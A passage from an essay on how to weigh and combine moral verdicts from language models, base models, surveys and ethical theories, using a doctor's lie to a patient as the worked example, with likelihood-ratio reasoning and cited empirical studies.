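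Full agreement nearly rules out company training as the explanation for the verdict, but it leaves a general dislike of lying slightly more probable than it was at the start. Only the theory tests that second explanation, and only weakly, because all the other sources are people or learned from people. When every other source condemns the act, dissent from the theory matters a great deal, while dissent from the base model hardly matters. If we could add only one more source, it should probably be a second theory that doesn't start from the intuition.

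### When sources disagree

Real tests seldom produce a unanimous result such as "all five condemn". The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that different methods often give discordant evidence, which supports different conclusions. Combining it requires a rule, which he calls an amalgamation function, and scientists rarely have one. Kuorikoski and Marchionni agree that such rules are rare, but reply that triangulation works in the same way when some of the evidence lowers the probability of the hypothesis. They add that we should be only as confident in the result as we are in the weights we give the sources. If we have no principled way to compare the sources, we should suspend judgment. Counting every source equally doesn't avoid the problem, since that is also a choice of weights.

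Some sources seem to conflict only because they address different questions. Lawlor and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence on blood pressure and heart disease. Genetic studies found the largest benefit from lower pressure, studies that followed people over time found a smaller one, and drug trials found the smallest. Known biases could not explain this, since they should have exaggerated the benefit in the follow-up studies and the trials. But the genetic studies compared people whose blood pressure had differed for about 55 years, while the follow-up studies covered about 13 years and the trials about 5. Once the researchers allowed for these differences in duration, the results were broadly consistent.

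Moral sources can seem to disagree because their verdicts are about different situations. Survey respondents who excuse a doctor for lying to a patient may assume that the doctor told the family the truth instead, while a theory's verdict against the doctor may be about a general policy of lying to patients. Getting each source's verdict on both situations would show whether the sources really disagree.

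If the disagreement is real, looking for faults only in the dissenters can reverse the verdict. Dissenters usually have some faults. The old-text model is small, the survey's translation was clumsy, and the theory has implications that few people accept. These may be good objections, but the sources on the other side have faults too. Suppose the doctor did nothing wrong, and we consult ten independent sources that are each right 80 percent of the time. On average, eight will excuse the doctor and two will condemn, which gives a ratio of about 4,000 to 1 for innocence. Someone who finds reasons to discard all eight is left with two condemnations and a ratio of 16 to 1 for guilt.

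To prevent this, we can set the grounds for exclusion before seeing any verdicts and apply the same grounds to every source. If small models are too unreliable to count, we should exclude them whether they excuse or condemn the doctor. Someone who doesn't know the verdicts could also decide which sources to exclude.

A verdict is stronger evidence when it goes against the source's lean than when it goes with it. Suppose that, in a place where doctors usually conceal bad news, a survey would yield a guilty verdict for half of all guilty doctors and a fifth of innocent ones. A guilty verdict would then favour guilt by a likelihood ratio of 2.5 to 1, while an innocent verdict would favour innocence by only 1.6 to 1. If the survey's verdict is innocent when other sources condemn the doctor, we can fairly give that dissent less weight only if we settled the direction of the survey's lean in advance.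 Otherwise, we could dismiss any dissenter by claiming a lean after seeing the verdict.

Often we know the weights only roughly. We can then test the conclusion's robustness by checking whether it holds across a range of weights. For instance, suppose three of four independent sources condemn, each with a ratio of 2 to 1 for guilt, and the fourth excuses. The combined evidence still favours guilt as long as the fourth source's ratio for innocence is below 8 to 1. If nobody would trust the fourth source that much, its exact weight doesn't change which side the evidence favours. If some sensible people would, we should say that the result depends on its weight.

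Even an unresolved conflict between sources can help us decide what to do next. When Lawlor and colleagues compared estimates of how a mother's blood sugar affects birthweight, higher blood sugar meant heavier babies by every method, but the sizes of the effect didn't fit any simple pattern. They concluded that more evidence was needed and named studies that would help, such as ones with repeated measurements over more of the pregnancy. If only the old-text model and the survey excuse the doctor, the natural next step is to find out which part of modern medical ethics the other sources depend on.

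### What we could do today

Some sources in this design take far more money and effort to consult than others. The cheapest tests vary the question put to existing models. Kim and Flanigan collected 972,000 answers for about 100 dollars in fees, plus ten hours on their own hardware. Models from other developers are equally easy to consult. So is an ethical theory, although working out what a theory of well-being implies may require evidence about patients that nobody has gathered.

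Base models are available for several open families, including some of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that Yu and colleagues compared. Companies with leading closed models generally keep their base models private, so outsiders can't run this comparison on the models that people use most. A base model is also awkward to question because it only continues text. We have to compare the probabilities it assigns to different continuations.

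A few researchers and hobbyists have trained models only on old text. These models tend to be small, partly because there is much less old text than new. A small model might excuse the doctor because it misunderstood the story. Training a capable model on old text alone would be expensive.

Researchers have already surveyed people on nearly the right question. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Leslie Blackhall and colleagues asked 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles whether a patient should learn of a diagnosis of cancer that has spread. Yes was the answer from 87 percent of European Americans and 88 percent of African Americans, compared with 65 percent of Mexican Americans and 47 percent of Korean Americans. These answers don't settle what the respondents would think of our doctor, because someone can believe that a doctor should stay silent and still object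 to a direct lie. To find out, researchers would have to present the actual case, carefully translated, to people in several countries.

Treur and colleagues acknowledge that triangulation takes more time and a wider range of expertise than a single-method study, and that it benefits the field more than the individual researcher. This is a particular problem in ethics because the easiest tests, such as new wordings and more models of the same kind, mainly rule out accidents of phrasing and the habits of one company. The explanations that most need testing involve influences that all the models share with the people they learned from, and the sources that could test these explanations are the hardest to get.
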